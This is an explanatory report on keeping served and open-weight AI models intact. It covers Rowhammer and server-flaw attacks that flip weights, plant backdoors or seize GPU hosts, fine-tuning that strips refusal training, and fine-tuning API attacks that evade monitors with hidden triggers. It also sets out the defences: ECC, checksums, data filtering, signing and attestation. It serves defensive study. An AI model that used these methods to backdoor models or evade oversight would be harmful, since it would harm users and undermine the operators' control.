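Publishing prompts helps outsiders only if the published text matches the text in use. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic replies, which xAI partly blamed on a line in the system prompt that told it not to be afraid of offending people. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison found that this line never appeared in the prompt's published history. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison suggested updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes into service.

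If the server accepts any prompt that an employee uploads, employees can skip a required review. Change control is stronger when the deployment system refuses any prompt that a second person has not approved, and records who approved it. This slows urgent corrections, so an operator also needs an emergency procedure that leaves a record.

### Flaws in the server software

Outsiders can sometimes reach a running model through a programming error in the inference server. In August 2025 the security company Wiz disclosed flaws in Triton, NVIDIA's inference server, that together let someone without an account run code on it. An oversized request produced an error message that included the name of a private region of the server's memory. Triton also let users share memory with the server, but it did not check whether a region named by a user was private. An attacker could therefore submit the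 leaked name, read and write the server's internal data, and then take control of the server. NVIDIA fixed the flaws in version 25.07.

vLLM, a popular open-source inference server, had a simpler flaw in an optional component that moves KV caches between machines. The component accepted pickle data, which can contain instructions, over network connections that required no password. Anyone who could reach those connections could run code on the server. The maintainers fixed this in version 0.8.5, in April 2025.

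An intruder who can run code on the server has the same permissions as the server program. These are usually enough to read users' questions and overwrite the weights in memory, for example with a small edit that plants a backdoor. Organisations that run open-weight models on their own machines have to install security fixes for the server software themselves. They can also keep the server off the public internet and allow connections only from the application that needs it.

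### How Rowhammer flips a bit

An attacker can also change stored numbers even if the software has no bugs. Memory chips store each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. The charge leaks away, so the chip refreshes every row many times a second. Each read from a row makes the neighbouring rows lose a little extra charge. If a program reads the same row often enough between two refreshes, a weak cell next to it can lose so much charge that its bit flips. This technique, called Rowhammer, lets attackers change a victim's memory just by reading their own.

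Researchers had used Rowhammer against ordinary computer memory for about a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (*GPUHammer*, 2025) made it work on a separate graphics processor (GPU). They attacked NVIDIA's RTX A6000, a workstation card that cloud companies also rent out. The card refreshes each memory row about every 23 milliseconds, and the weakest cell they found flipped after about 12,300 reads of a nearby row.

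The memory has a built-in defence that tracks up to 16 heavily used rows in each bank (a block of rows that share circuitry) and refreshes their neighbours early. The attack avoids this defence by hammering more rows than the memory can track. The program could make about 393,000 reads between refreshes, so when it hammered 24 rows, it could read each one about 16,400 times, more than the 12,300 needed to flip a bit. Hammering 16 rows or fewer flipped no bits. After about 30 hours of hammering on each of four banks, the researchers had found eight bits they could flip.

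### What one flipped bit does to a model

Eight bits out of the hundreds of billions on the card may seem harmless, but the effect of a flip depends on which part of a number it hits. Many models store each weight as a 16-bit number with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent E and ten for a fraction f between 0 and 1:

value = ± 2^(E − 15) × (1 + f)

For the weight 0.5, f is 0 and E is 14, which is 01110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11110, or 30, so the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. Nearly all of a model's weights are smaller than 1, so this bit is normally 0, and changing it to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. One weight of that size can outweigh everything else the model computes. Flipping the lowest fraction bit of 0.5 changes the weight by less than 0.0005.

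Lin and colleagues tried four of their bit flips on five image classifiers. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit. One of these reduced ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%, about what random guessing would achieve with 1,000 categories. The other four classifiers did equally badly. The two remaining flips hit the fraction and lowered accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

The researchers had to get the victim's weights into memory containing a bit they could flip. They assumed that two customers take turns on one GPU and share a memory manager that immediately reuses freed memory. The attacker first finds a flippable bit in its own memory, then frees the memory containing it but keeps the surrounding rows. When the victim loads a model, some of its weights land in the freed memory, and the attacker hammers the neighbouring rows. If the flip hits an unimportant weight, the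 attacker shifts the victim's memory and tries again. On average, eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of a classifier's accuracy.

An attack that makes a model suddenly get everything wrong is easy to notice, so it is closer to sabotage than to secret tampering. More selective bit flips are also possible. Yamamoto and Matsuura's *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) cites one physical Rowhammer attack that planted a backdoor in a neural network with a single flip, and another that disabled a language model's safety training on a GPU.

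### From a flipped bit to control of the machine

Four later papers demonstrate Rowhammer attacks that take over the computer containing the GPU. The attacks target the page table, which maps the addresses a program uses to physical locations in memory. A program can normally reach only the locations in its own page table, and the GPU keeps these tables in the same memory as everything else.

The attacker arranges for part of its own page table to lie on a flippable bit. Flipping that bit makes one entry point to another part of the table, which the attacker can then rewrite as if it were ordinary data. By writing new entries, the attacker can read and change anything in the GPU's memory. In *GDDRHammer*, Hu, Brown and colleagues also gained access to all of the host computer's memory by changing a page-table field that determines whether an entry refers to the GPU's memory or the host's.

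The IOMMU, which restricts the parts of host memory that a device can reach, blocks that last step, though it is off on many systems. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) bypassed it by corrupting data that NVIDIA's driver, a highly privileged program on the host, reads from memory the GPU is allowed to write to. This gave an ordinary program full administrator control even with the IOMMU on.

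The number of bits an attacker can flip has also risen sharply. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier attacks spent most of their reads on decoy rows, and that the memory applies its defence much less often than earlier researchers had assumed. The team could therefore concentrate on the rows next to the victim row for longer and read each up to 6.6 times as often.

| Attack | Cards with bit flips | Average flips per bank on an RTX A6000 | Control of the host |
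|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 2 | Not attempted |
| Wan, in *GeForge* | RTX A6000, RTX 3060 | 2.2 | Yes, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 5.6 | Yes, even with the IOMMU on |
| GDDRHammer | Nearly all the RTX A6000s tested | 129 | Yes, with the IOMMU off |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 14,311 | Yes, even with error correction on |

The averages for GeForge and GPUBreach come from *GPUThor*, which also lists 94.8 for GDDRHammer, whereas Hu and colleagues report 129. On the most vulnerable card, an RTX A5000, GPUThor flipped 23,597 bits per bank. More flips make an attack faster, because the attacker spends less time looking for a usable one. Taking over a machine with an RTX A6000 took almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's method and 1.1 minutes with GPUThor's.

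An attacker who can write anywhere in the GPU's memory is a more serious threat to a model's users than a random bit flip, because the attacker can change chosen weights to chosen values. The Lazarus backdoor needed changes to fewer than ten neurons. The attacker can also do damage without changing the weights. In one GPUBreach experiment, Lin and colleagues altered a single instruction in the GPU's matrix-multiplication code, and the accuracy of the models using it fell from as much as 80% to 0%.

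### Altered answers from a shared cache

An attacker can also target the KV cache, which is in the same memory. By default, vLLM shares one cached copy of a common opening among all prompts that begin with it, which also makes timing leaks possible. If one number in the shared copy changes, the model uses the wrong number for every later prompt with that opening.

In an April 2026 study, Yamamoto and Matsuura measured how much damage a flipped bit in vLLM's cache could do. They used a program instead of Rowhammer to flip the exact bit they wanted, so their results describe the worst case, in which an attacker can flip any chosen bit. In 2,400 trials with Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, they flipped one bit at a time and compared the model's answers before and after.

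The cache used a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. For 13 of the 16 bit positions, flips almost always left the text coherent but changed between 20% and 50% of the answers on average. The other three positions were the top exponent bits. Flipping the highest one changed 92% of answers and turned most of them into repetitive nonsense, which an operator could detect automatically.

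The study counted any difference in wording as a changed answer, so a changed answer was not necessarily worse. In one example, the model suggested "Oxygen" instead of "Helium" as a name to display above a drawing of an atom. The attacker in these trials could not choose what the new answer said. But a clinic could not rely on every change being harmless, and readers of an altered answer would have no correct version to compare it with.

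The fault affected only prompts that shared the corrupted opening. In 120 further trials, the model's answers to prompts with a different opening stayed exactly the same. This makes the fault harder to find than a corrupted weight, which can affect every user. Answers also kept changing at about the same rate over the next 100 prompts, because nothing caused the server to discard the corrupted copy.

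*CacheTrap* (Al Nahian, Almalky and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that flips one bit in a language model's cache to push the model towards a chosen wrong category when it is classifying text. An attacker can search for a suitable location in advance on their own copy of the model, using public data, and needs to know only which model the victim runs. The same location worked across different classification tasks on five open-source models. Because the flip affects only temporary data, someone who later inspects the weights and the user's text will find no trace of it.

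Nobody has yet used Rowhammer to corrupt a shared prompt prefix in a live service. The attacker would have to find out that the prefix is in the cache, get it stored in memory that contains a flippable bit, and hope that the bit flips in the useful direction. Yamamoto and Matsuura note that researchers have demonstrated some of these steps separately. They offered a patch to vLLM's maintainers, who declined it because they did not consider the attack plausible in current deployments.

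### Error-correcting memory

NVIDIA's main advice against Rowhammer is to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra check bits with the data. On the RTX A6000, each 16 bytes of data appear to have one byte of check bits. The hardware can repair one flipped bit in each group and detect two. ECC would have stopped the GPUHammer attack because its bit flips were all isolated.

ECC takes up 6.25% of the memory, or 3 of the card's 48 gigabytes. It slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% in the GPUHammer tests, so some operators leave it off. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC disabled by default. The provider they used for some of the GPUThor tests did not let customers turn it on.

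GPUThor showed that ECC is no longer enough to protect these cards. The attack flips so many bits that two or three sometimes fall in the same group of bits checked by ECC. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 double errors and one triple error in four banks of an A6000. A double error shuts down the GPU until someone resets it, and the attack could cause about one an hour. If each reset takes 20 minutes, an attacker could keep the GPU out of service for more than five hours a day.

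An attacker could still take over the machine with ECC on. After a double error, the GPU keeps running programs for about 10 milliseconds, and the attack needed less than one millisecond to gain control of a host with its IOMMU off. A triple error is worse, because the hardware treats it as a single error, corrects the wrong bit and keeps running. The triple-error attack worked even with the IOMMU on. But finding suitable bits without triggering an error alert took about four days, compared with about a minute with ECC off. ECC is therefore still worth using, because the delay gives an operator a chance to notice the attack.

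An operator can watch for an attack on the model's memory by monitoring the number of errors that ECC repairs, which should rise sharply during an attack. But the count is unreliable after a few thousand errors. A lasting fix probably has to come from memory makers, through stronger error-correcting codes or chips that count how often a program opens each row.

### Separating customers

GPUHammer's attack on another customer's weights works only if both customers have data in the same memory bank. NVIDIA's server cards can divide their memory so that each customer gets separate banks, and an operator can also give each customer a whole GPU. Either measure should prevent one customer from flipping another's bits directly, but a customer with its own GPU pays for it even when it is idle.

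Separating customers doesn't stop the takeover attacks, because they work even when only one customer is on the machine. An ordinary program with access to the GPU can gain administrator control of the host. The program could come from a customer who has rented the whole card, or it could be a malicious component that a developer installed without knowing what it did. Turning on the IOMMU blocks some of these attacks with little inconvenience, but it doesn't block GPUBreach.

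### Checksums while the model runs

A checksum is a short number computed from a larger piece of data, and it changes if the data does. An operator can compute one for the weights after loading them, then repeat the calculation at intervals and reload the model if the result differs. For a model with 8 billion weights of 16 bits each, every check must read 16 gigabytes. An A6000 GPU can read about 768 gigabytes a second, so a check would take at least a fiftieth of a second, which is a small delay if it happens once a minute. But users may receive wrong answers from an altered model between checks.

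The KV cache needs its own checksums because its contents change constantly. Yamamoto and Matsuura's patch computes a checksum when the server stores a shared prompt opening and checks it each time another prompt uses that opening. If the checksums don't match, the server discards the stored copy and recomputes it from the weights. In a test, the patch caught all 120 bit flips and raised no false alarms. A flip just after a check can still affect one batch of answers.

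The patch did not measurably slow the server, but the test handled one prompt at a time on a machine whose processor and GPU share memory. On an ordinary server, every check would have to move data between the processor and the GPU, about 2.25 megabytes for each 16 tokens of shared text. This would probably slow a busy service noticeably.

Checksums are effective against stray bit flips but much less effective against an attacker who controls the machine. In the GPUBreach experiment that altered code rather than weights, a checksum on the weights would still have matched. An attacker with administrator access could also change the stored checksum or turn off the program that checks it. Detecting such an attacker requires evidence from outside the operating system, such as attestation, a signed hardware report of what the machine is running.

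### How realistic are these attacks in a large data centre?

The hardware attacks require the attacker to run their own program on the GPU, which someone who only types questions into a chatbot can't do. A large commercial model also tends to fill several GPUs by itself, leaving no room for anyone else's program. The most exposed systems are shared workstations, university clusters and smaller cloud services that let several customers take turns on one GPU.

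Large data centres also mostly use a different kind of memory, HBM, on which these attacks have not worked. GPUHammer flipped no bits on an A100, a common data-centre card, and GPUThor flipped none on an A30. HBM in recent cards has error correction built into the chips, which may hide single flips. GPUThor also failed on several cards with memory more like the A6000's, including the A10, L4 and L40.

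These failures are weak evidence that the cards are safe, because the researchers tried patterns they had developed for the A6000. The A6000 itself looked fairly resistant in July 2025, when 30 hours of hammering produced about two flips per bank. Fourteen months later, a better pattern produced more than 14,000 in a day.

For now, someone who wants to alter a model in a large data centre has easier options than Rowhammer. The Grok incident required only permission to edit a text file and a way round the review, and exploiting the Triton flaws required only a network connection. Operators of these services should therefore secure the process for changing prompts and install server updates before addressing Rowhammer. On a shared A6000, an operator should also turn on ECC and the IOMMU, and should not let strangers run programs on a card that is serving a model.

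## Can released weights be made to resist harmful retraining?

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can train their copy further until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. A cryptographic signature could show that the copy differs from the official checkpoint, but the person who altered it has no reason to check. The developer's filters and monitoring run on the developer's servers and don't cover the copy, so any protection has to be in the weights.

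Most safeguards in the weights are shallow. Alignment, the later training that teaches a model to decline some requests, changes the model's responses much more than the information stored in its weights, so a little more fine-tuning can reverse it, even by accident. In *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuning on harmless data also made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

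Researchers have tried two main ways to make a model's protections survive retraining. One is to train the model against simulated attacks. The other is to remove dangerous material from the original training data, much as developers remove personal details, so that the model never learns it.

### Training against simulated attacks

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced a method called TAR. The developer first applies an ordinary safeguard, such as one that makes the model do no better than guessing on questions about biological weapons. The training program then repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model, measures how well the safeguard survived, and adjusts the original weights θ to reduce

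λ₁ × average of L_TR(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack, and L_TR is low if that model still lacks the forbidden knowledge. L_retain is low if the model still handles ordinary text well, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. Without L_retain, the program could succeed by filling the weights with noise, which would make the model useless.

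Tamirisa and colleagues found that L_TR worked better when it rewarded uncertainty, because the attacked model then kept spreading its probability over many possible next tokens. They also tried the more obvious choice of rewarding a large error on the forbidden text, but the simulated attacker's error rose sharply for the first few steps (updates of the weights) and then fell again.

The researchers tested TAR against up to 26 attacks and reported that its safeguards could withstand hundreds of retraining steps. They assumed that an attacker would not spend a large fraction of the original training cost, since anyone with that much money could train a model without safeguards.

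### The same attacks, run again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated three of the attacks on a published TAR model. The test used four-choice questions about weapons-related biology, on which guessing would score 25%. In the original tests, two of the attacks had failed completely and the third had raised the score to about 45%. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, changing only the random choices made during training. The best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to the model's score before TAR.

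Small changes to the training settings made the attacks succeed more consistently. TAR seemed to work mainly by making the first steps of retraining unstable, so it gave little protection when training stayed stable. A second defence, RepNoise, had a similar weakness. Its designers had always presented the attacker's data in the same order, and shuffling the data defeated it in some runs.

Retraining the TAR model on ordinary biology text that excluded the forbidden material also restored most of its score, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The same was true of the email addresses that models stopped producing and later produced again.

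Qi and colleagues also objected to how TAR's designers averaged the original results. By then, the designers were reporting an average over 28 attacks, 20 of which varied one method on the same data. An attacker can try many variations and keep whichever works, so the defense's worst result matters more than its average.

Hossain and colleagues carried out this kind of search systematically. They tried nine attack methods on 21 models, five of which had published defences, with 40 combinations of settings for each pairing of attack and model. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. The most harmful version of every model scored above 0.74 for harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12 compared with the same model undefended, but even before an attack, the TAR model answered about 18%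 of the general questions correctly, while the undefended model answered about 45%. In smaller trials, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to alter as those with 8 billion.

Some defences did better against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster reduced one model's post-attack score from 0.56 to 0.07, though another model's fell only to 0.41. Such defences might keep a company from accidentally removing safeguards when it adapts a model, but they are unlikely to stop someone who intends to.

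### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on filtered data. They used a language model to list key terms from about 24,000 documents on weapons-related biology. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms, about 8% of the total. The strictest filter removed all of these documents, while another used a small classifier to check some of them and keep the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training, and the models did as well on unrelated tests as one trained on unfiltered data.

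The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out. That was more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text also failed to bring the knowledge back, although it had done so in models protected with TAR.

The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use information supplied in the prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions they otherwise could not answer. Adding circuit breaking, a method that disrupts how a model processes text on chosen topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text. This weakness may matter less when the text is easy to find,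 since a person could read it without the model, but a model might still help someone who can't understand it.

Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested another group's model, which was trained on data filtered for harmful content in general, and found that it was not consistently harder to retrain than unfiltered models. Their explanation is that precise scientific facts come from few documents, whereas a model can learn to be abusive from almost anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes filtering as more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

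### Finer filters and removable modules

Removing whole documents from training data also removes harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the model did as well as an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the computation.

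Retraining that model to the level of an unfiltered one took 13 times as many tokens as undoing a leading unlearning method. Retraining a model built with whole-document filtering, the approach in *Deep Ignorance*, took only 1.5 times as many. That advantage is much smaller than the one *Deep Ignorance* reported, although the two studies differed in subject, model size and the methods they compared with filtering.

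A developer may also want a full version of the model for trusted users. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added small modules to a model and directed most of what it learned about each sensitive subject, such as virology, into one of them. Deleting a module removes most of that knowledge, so a developer could keep the complete model on its own servers and publish the weights without the module. Models with deleted modules resisted retraining about as well as models trained on filtered data. However, the simulated attacker had only about half a million tokens to train on, and Roland and colleagues expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the knowledge.

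The most discouraging result concerns models that predict the properties of proteins. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) left viral proteins out of the training data, which made the models worse at predicting those proteins and hardly affected the rest. Retraining on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance. For the largest model, with 3 billion weights, this took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 graphics processor and cost $47 to $79. The tests measured how well the models predicted viral proteins but did not measure the models' ability to cause harm.

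### When the provider keeps the weights

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model by uploading examples. The customer never receives the weights, so the provider can screen the examples, test the finished model before anyone uses it, monitor its answers and withdraw it if something is wrong.

Screening examples one at a time can miss a harmful dataset, because every example in it may look innocent. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, demonstrated this on OpenAI's service with attacks that used only harmless-looking examples. The attacks also evaded a stronger monitoring system the researchers had built, which caught other attacks. Testing the finished model can fail too, because the model may behave well until the customer uses a trigger or code that only they know.

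Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI agent to detect adversarial fine-tuning. The agent could read the training examples, question the model before and after fine-tuning, and design its own tests. They tried it on eight attacks that ordinary content moderation had missed and on five harmless fine-tuned models, auditing each 20 times. With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of the attacks at a false-positive rate of 1%. Reading the examples alone, it caught 23.1%.

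The 1% rate comes from one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless models. When the researchers raised the threshold enough to eliminate that false alarm, the agent caught only 6.2% of attacks, although a version with fewer tools caught 45.3%. If one customer in 1,000 were malicious, only about 5% of the jobs flagged at a 56.2% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate would be real attacks. A provider could use the agent to choose jobs for people to review, but should not rely on it to block customers automatically.

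### Is durable protection possible?

Sceptics point to the price of retraining, which is trivial for someone planning serious harm. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* cost about $200, and Maiwald and colleagues put a single retraining run at about $50.

O'Brien and colleagues agree that 10,000 steps is not much, but expect suitable data to be harder to get than computing power. The dataset they used and its test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though the dataset contains only relatively harmless material. Collecting dangerous text might require an expert, who would need the model less. This argument depends on the subject, and it fails for viral proteins because most of the relevant sequences are already public.

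The other disagreement is about the effect of model size. Maiwald and colleagues found that retraining cost more for larger models, rising from about $15 for one with 650 million weights to at most $79 for one with 3 billion, and they suggest the cost could become an obstacle for much larger ones. In their tests, larger models also needed more retraining relative to their original training. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less. They had trained their larger models on more data, whereas Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount for every size, so the results don't necessarily conflict. Neither study tested models close to the size of the largest open-weight ones.

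On present evidence, no method reliably stops a determined person with suitable data and modest computing power. Filtering can still make harmful retraining harder for people who lack the data, and it protects against accidental recovery. A developer that considers some knowledge too dangerous to release should therefore not rely on filtering alone to make publishing the weights safe.

### What a fair test has to specify

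Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes. A TL-15 rating means a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. It doesn't cover other tools or longer attacks. A claim about a model's resistance to retraining should likewise include the attacker's budget, data and access. The tests so far have used very different budgets.

| Study | Defence | Retraining used in the test | Result |
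|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | TAR | 1,000 steps | Most of the knowledge restored in the best runs |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Filtered documents | 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens | Substantial resistance |
| Roland and colleagues | Deleted modules | About 0.5 million tokens | About as resistant as filtering |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Filtered protein data | 5,000 steps, about 1.3 billion tokens | Lost performance almost entirely restored |

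The number of steps is a poor measure of how much retraining an attacker did, because a step can include any amount of data. The protein models were trained for half as many steps as the models in *Deep Ignorance* but on about four times as many tokens. Testers should also report the number of tokens, the compute used, and whether the attacker had to collect the data or received it ready-made.

Defenses against retraining leave other attacks open to anyone who has the weights. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that well-known methods requiring no fine-tuning raised the success rate of harmful requests against protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* makes the same point, noting that someone who runs a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal calculations at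 much lower cost than retraining. For a filtered model, a fair test should also let the attacker supply documents in the prompt.

Testers should repeat each attack with different random choices, report the worst result, and check that the altered model is still useful. When Hossain and colleagues looked only for the most harmful answers, one model's score on general questions fell from 59% to 18%, so it might not have been very useful. *TamperTest* measures safety and ability throughout retraining, so it would also detect a model that becomes dangerous partway through and then deteriorates.

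People other than a safeguard's designers should test whether it resists retraining. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that designers often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while the best result in outside tests was several hundred. Tse and colleagues say worst-case testing with hostile fine-tuning is necessary before releasing weights, but few developers report doing it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) could identify only one leading open-weight release, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from such pre-release tests.

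## How can one check that the model being served is the approved one?

Between the developer and a clinic's patients, a checkpoint may pass through a model-sharing site, someone who compresses it for smaller computers, and a company that runs it on rented servers. Someone could alter or replace it at any of these points, so a check at one point can't rule out a later change.

### Hashes and signatures

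A cryptographic hash is a fixed-length number computed from a file, like a checksum designed to resist deliberate forgery. SHA-256, a common choice, produces 256 bits. Changing one bit of a checkpoint changes about half the bits of its hash. An attacker would need around 2^256 attempts to find a different file with the same hash, far more than any computer could make. If a clinic's copy has the same hash as the developer's checkpoint, the two files are therefore identical.

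The clinic also needs a trustworthy source for the developer's hash. Someone who uploads a backdoored model can post its hash on the same page, and the model will match it. Tanveer (2026) notes in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* that a hash supplied with a malicious file doesn't show that the file is harmless. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing is for the bad days* that a recorded hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not that it was ever the right file.

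A digital signature ties the hash to an issuer. The developer computes the signature from the hash with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for an altered file.

Users still have to know whose signature to expect. An attacker with a lookalike account name can sign a malicious model under that name, and the signature will be valid. IBM therefore tells users of its Granite models to check that the signer was granite.preview@ibm.com.

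### The OpenSSF signing standard

A model usually consists of several files. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to sign them together, developed through the Open Source Security Foundation. The publisher's program hashes every file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. The user's program recomputes the hashes and compares them with those in the manifest. The manifest can cover the tokenizer and settings as well as the weights. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model.

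OMS protects only the files on the list. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers of open models often sign only some of their files and change templates or settings afterwards. An attacker can then alter the template without invalidating the signature. Signing the complete bundle and checking it when the model runs would have stopped the attack in that study.

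A thief who steals a private key can sign anything in its owner's name. OMS works with ordinary keys, but its developers recommend a service called Sigstore. The publisher proves its identity by logging in to an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate and records the signing in a public log. The publisher has no long-lived key to protect, and it can search the log for signatures it didn't make.

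Some large publishers already use the standard. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a trial in which Kaggle, Google's model-sharing site, signed each model with the uploader's identity during upload. IBM still labels its signing feature experimental.

A signature helps only if someone checks it. In a July podcast from OpenSSF (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind OMS, said that PyTorch and similar libraries could check signatures automatically in the future. Operators can require the check themselves. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents a tool that verifies a model's signature before any program on a group of servers may use it.

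### Copies that are supposed to differ

Fine-tuned, merged and compressed copies have different hashes from the original even if nobody has tampered with them. The person who made a copy can sign it, but the signature shows only who published it. Liu and Tsai (2026) note in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that someone who adds a backdoor while compressing a model can produce a signature as valid as an honest publisher's.

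A provenance record is a signed statement of where a file came from, which can include the source files and the process that produced it. *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes the December 2024 compromise of the software project Ultralytics. The first malicious releases came from the project's own release process and had valid records. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a stolen access token, and those files had no records, which helped investigators tell the two groups apart. A missing record can therefore reveal an unauthorised upload, but a compromised release process can still produce valid records.

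Anyone with the original weights and the exact recipe can check a compressed model by repeating the compression and comparing hashes. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of GGUF files on Hugging Face in August 2026. None recorded everything needed to repeat the compression. The inputs were available for up to 148 of them, but these lacked a full record of how the publisher had built the compression program.

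Those build settings can change the weights. Some processors compute a × b + c in one operation and round once, while others also round the product before adding c. With two significant digits, 1.2 × 1.2 − 1.4 is 0.04 if the computer rounds only at the end, but 0 if it first rounds 1.44 to 1.4. Such differences are tiny in practice, but they can change which compressed values the program chooses, and therefore the file's hash.

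Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four of the collections. They reproduced one using only the information on the model pages. When they also matched the rounding behaviour and the precision used for each part of the model, they reproduced seven on an ordinary PC processor. A single build setting made the results agree across their test machines for most compression formats, with no measurable loss of quality. Better records would therefore make many compressed copies easy to check.

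Merging is often a weighted average of the parents' weights, so others can check it by repeating it. Fine-tuning is harder to check, because repeating it takes as much computation as the original training and may give slightly different weights. A publisher who uses LoRA can leave the base model unchanged and sign the adapter separately, so that users can still check the base against its developer's signature. For other fine-tuned models, users mostly have to trust the trainer's record. Maruseac said the next major version of OMS would combine several signed statements in one file, including statements that one model is a compressed version of another.

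### Tracing a model's family

Many publishers don't say where a model came from. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that publishers named a base model for 29.6% of 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, and training datasets for 7.1%. Some of the models without a named base are original models, which don't have one.

The French regulator CNIL has built Genmod, a tool that uses public information from Hugging Face to show a model's ancestors and descendants. CNIL's *AI* (2026) announced a faster version in August 2026, with weekly updates. If researchers discover that a model has memorised someone's telephone number, they can use Genmod to find later models that may also contain it, which could help the person exercise their rights under data-protection law.

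Genmod can't reveal a connection that isn't in any public record. Researchers are also developing ways to infer a model's ancestry from the model itself, and developers can put identifying patterns in the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, making these patterns survive later changes is an unsolved problem.

### How attestation works

An operator can check a downloaded file on its own disk, but a patient using the clinic's chatbot can't inspect the server. Attestation gives remote users evidence from confidential-computing hardware, which runs the server software in an encrypted area called a trusted execution environment. A typical exchange works as follows.

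1. The provider publishes the server software, or at least its expected hash.
2. As the server starts, the hardware hashes each component and combines the results into a measurement. One common method updates the measurement m with each component c by computing new m = H(old m ‖ H(c)), where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two values. Changing, omitting or reordering a component gives a different final value.
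3. The user's device sends a random number. The server creates an encryption key pair, and the hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the server's public key. The random number prevents the server from reusing an old report.
4. The device checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the published value.
5. If everything matches, the device encrypts the question with the server's public key and sends it.

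Large models run mainly on GPUs, which need the same protection. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system in which an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU each produce a report. The GPU releases the keys for its encrypted connections only after the reports pass the checks.

The measurement may cover only the software, because a server usually loads the weights later as data. A user who checks only that the inference server is genuine could therefore still receive answers from a substituted model. To identify the model as well, the measured software must contain the hash of the approved checkpoint and load only weights that match it.

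### Private inference services

Apple uses attestation for Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it. Researchers can inspect the listed software, and Apple can't secretly give one user a server running an unlisted version.

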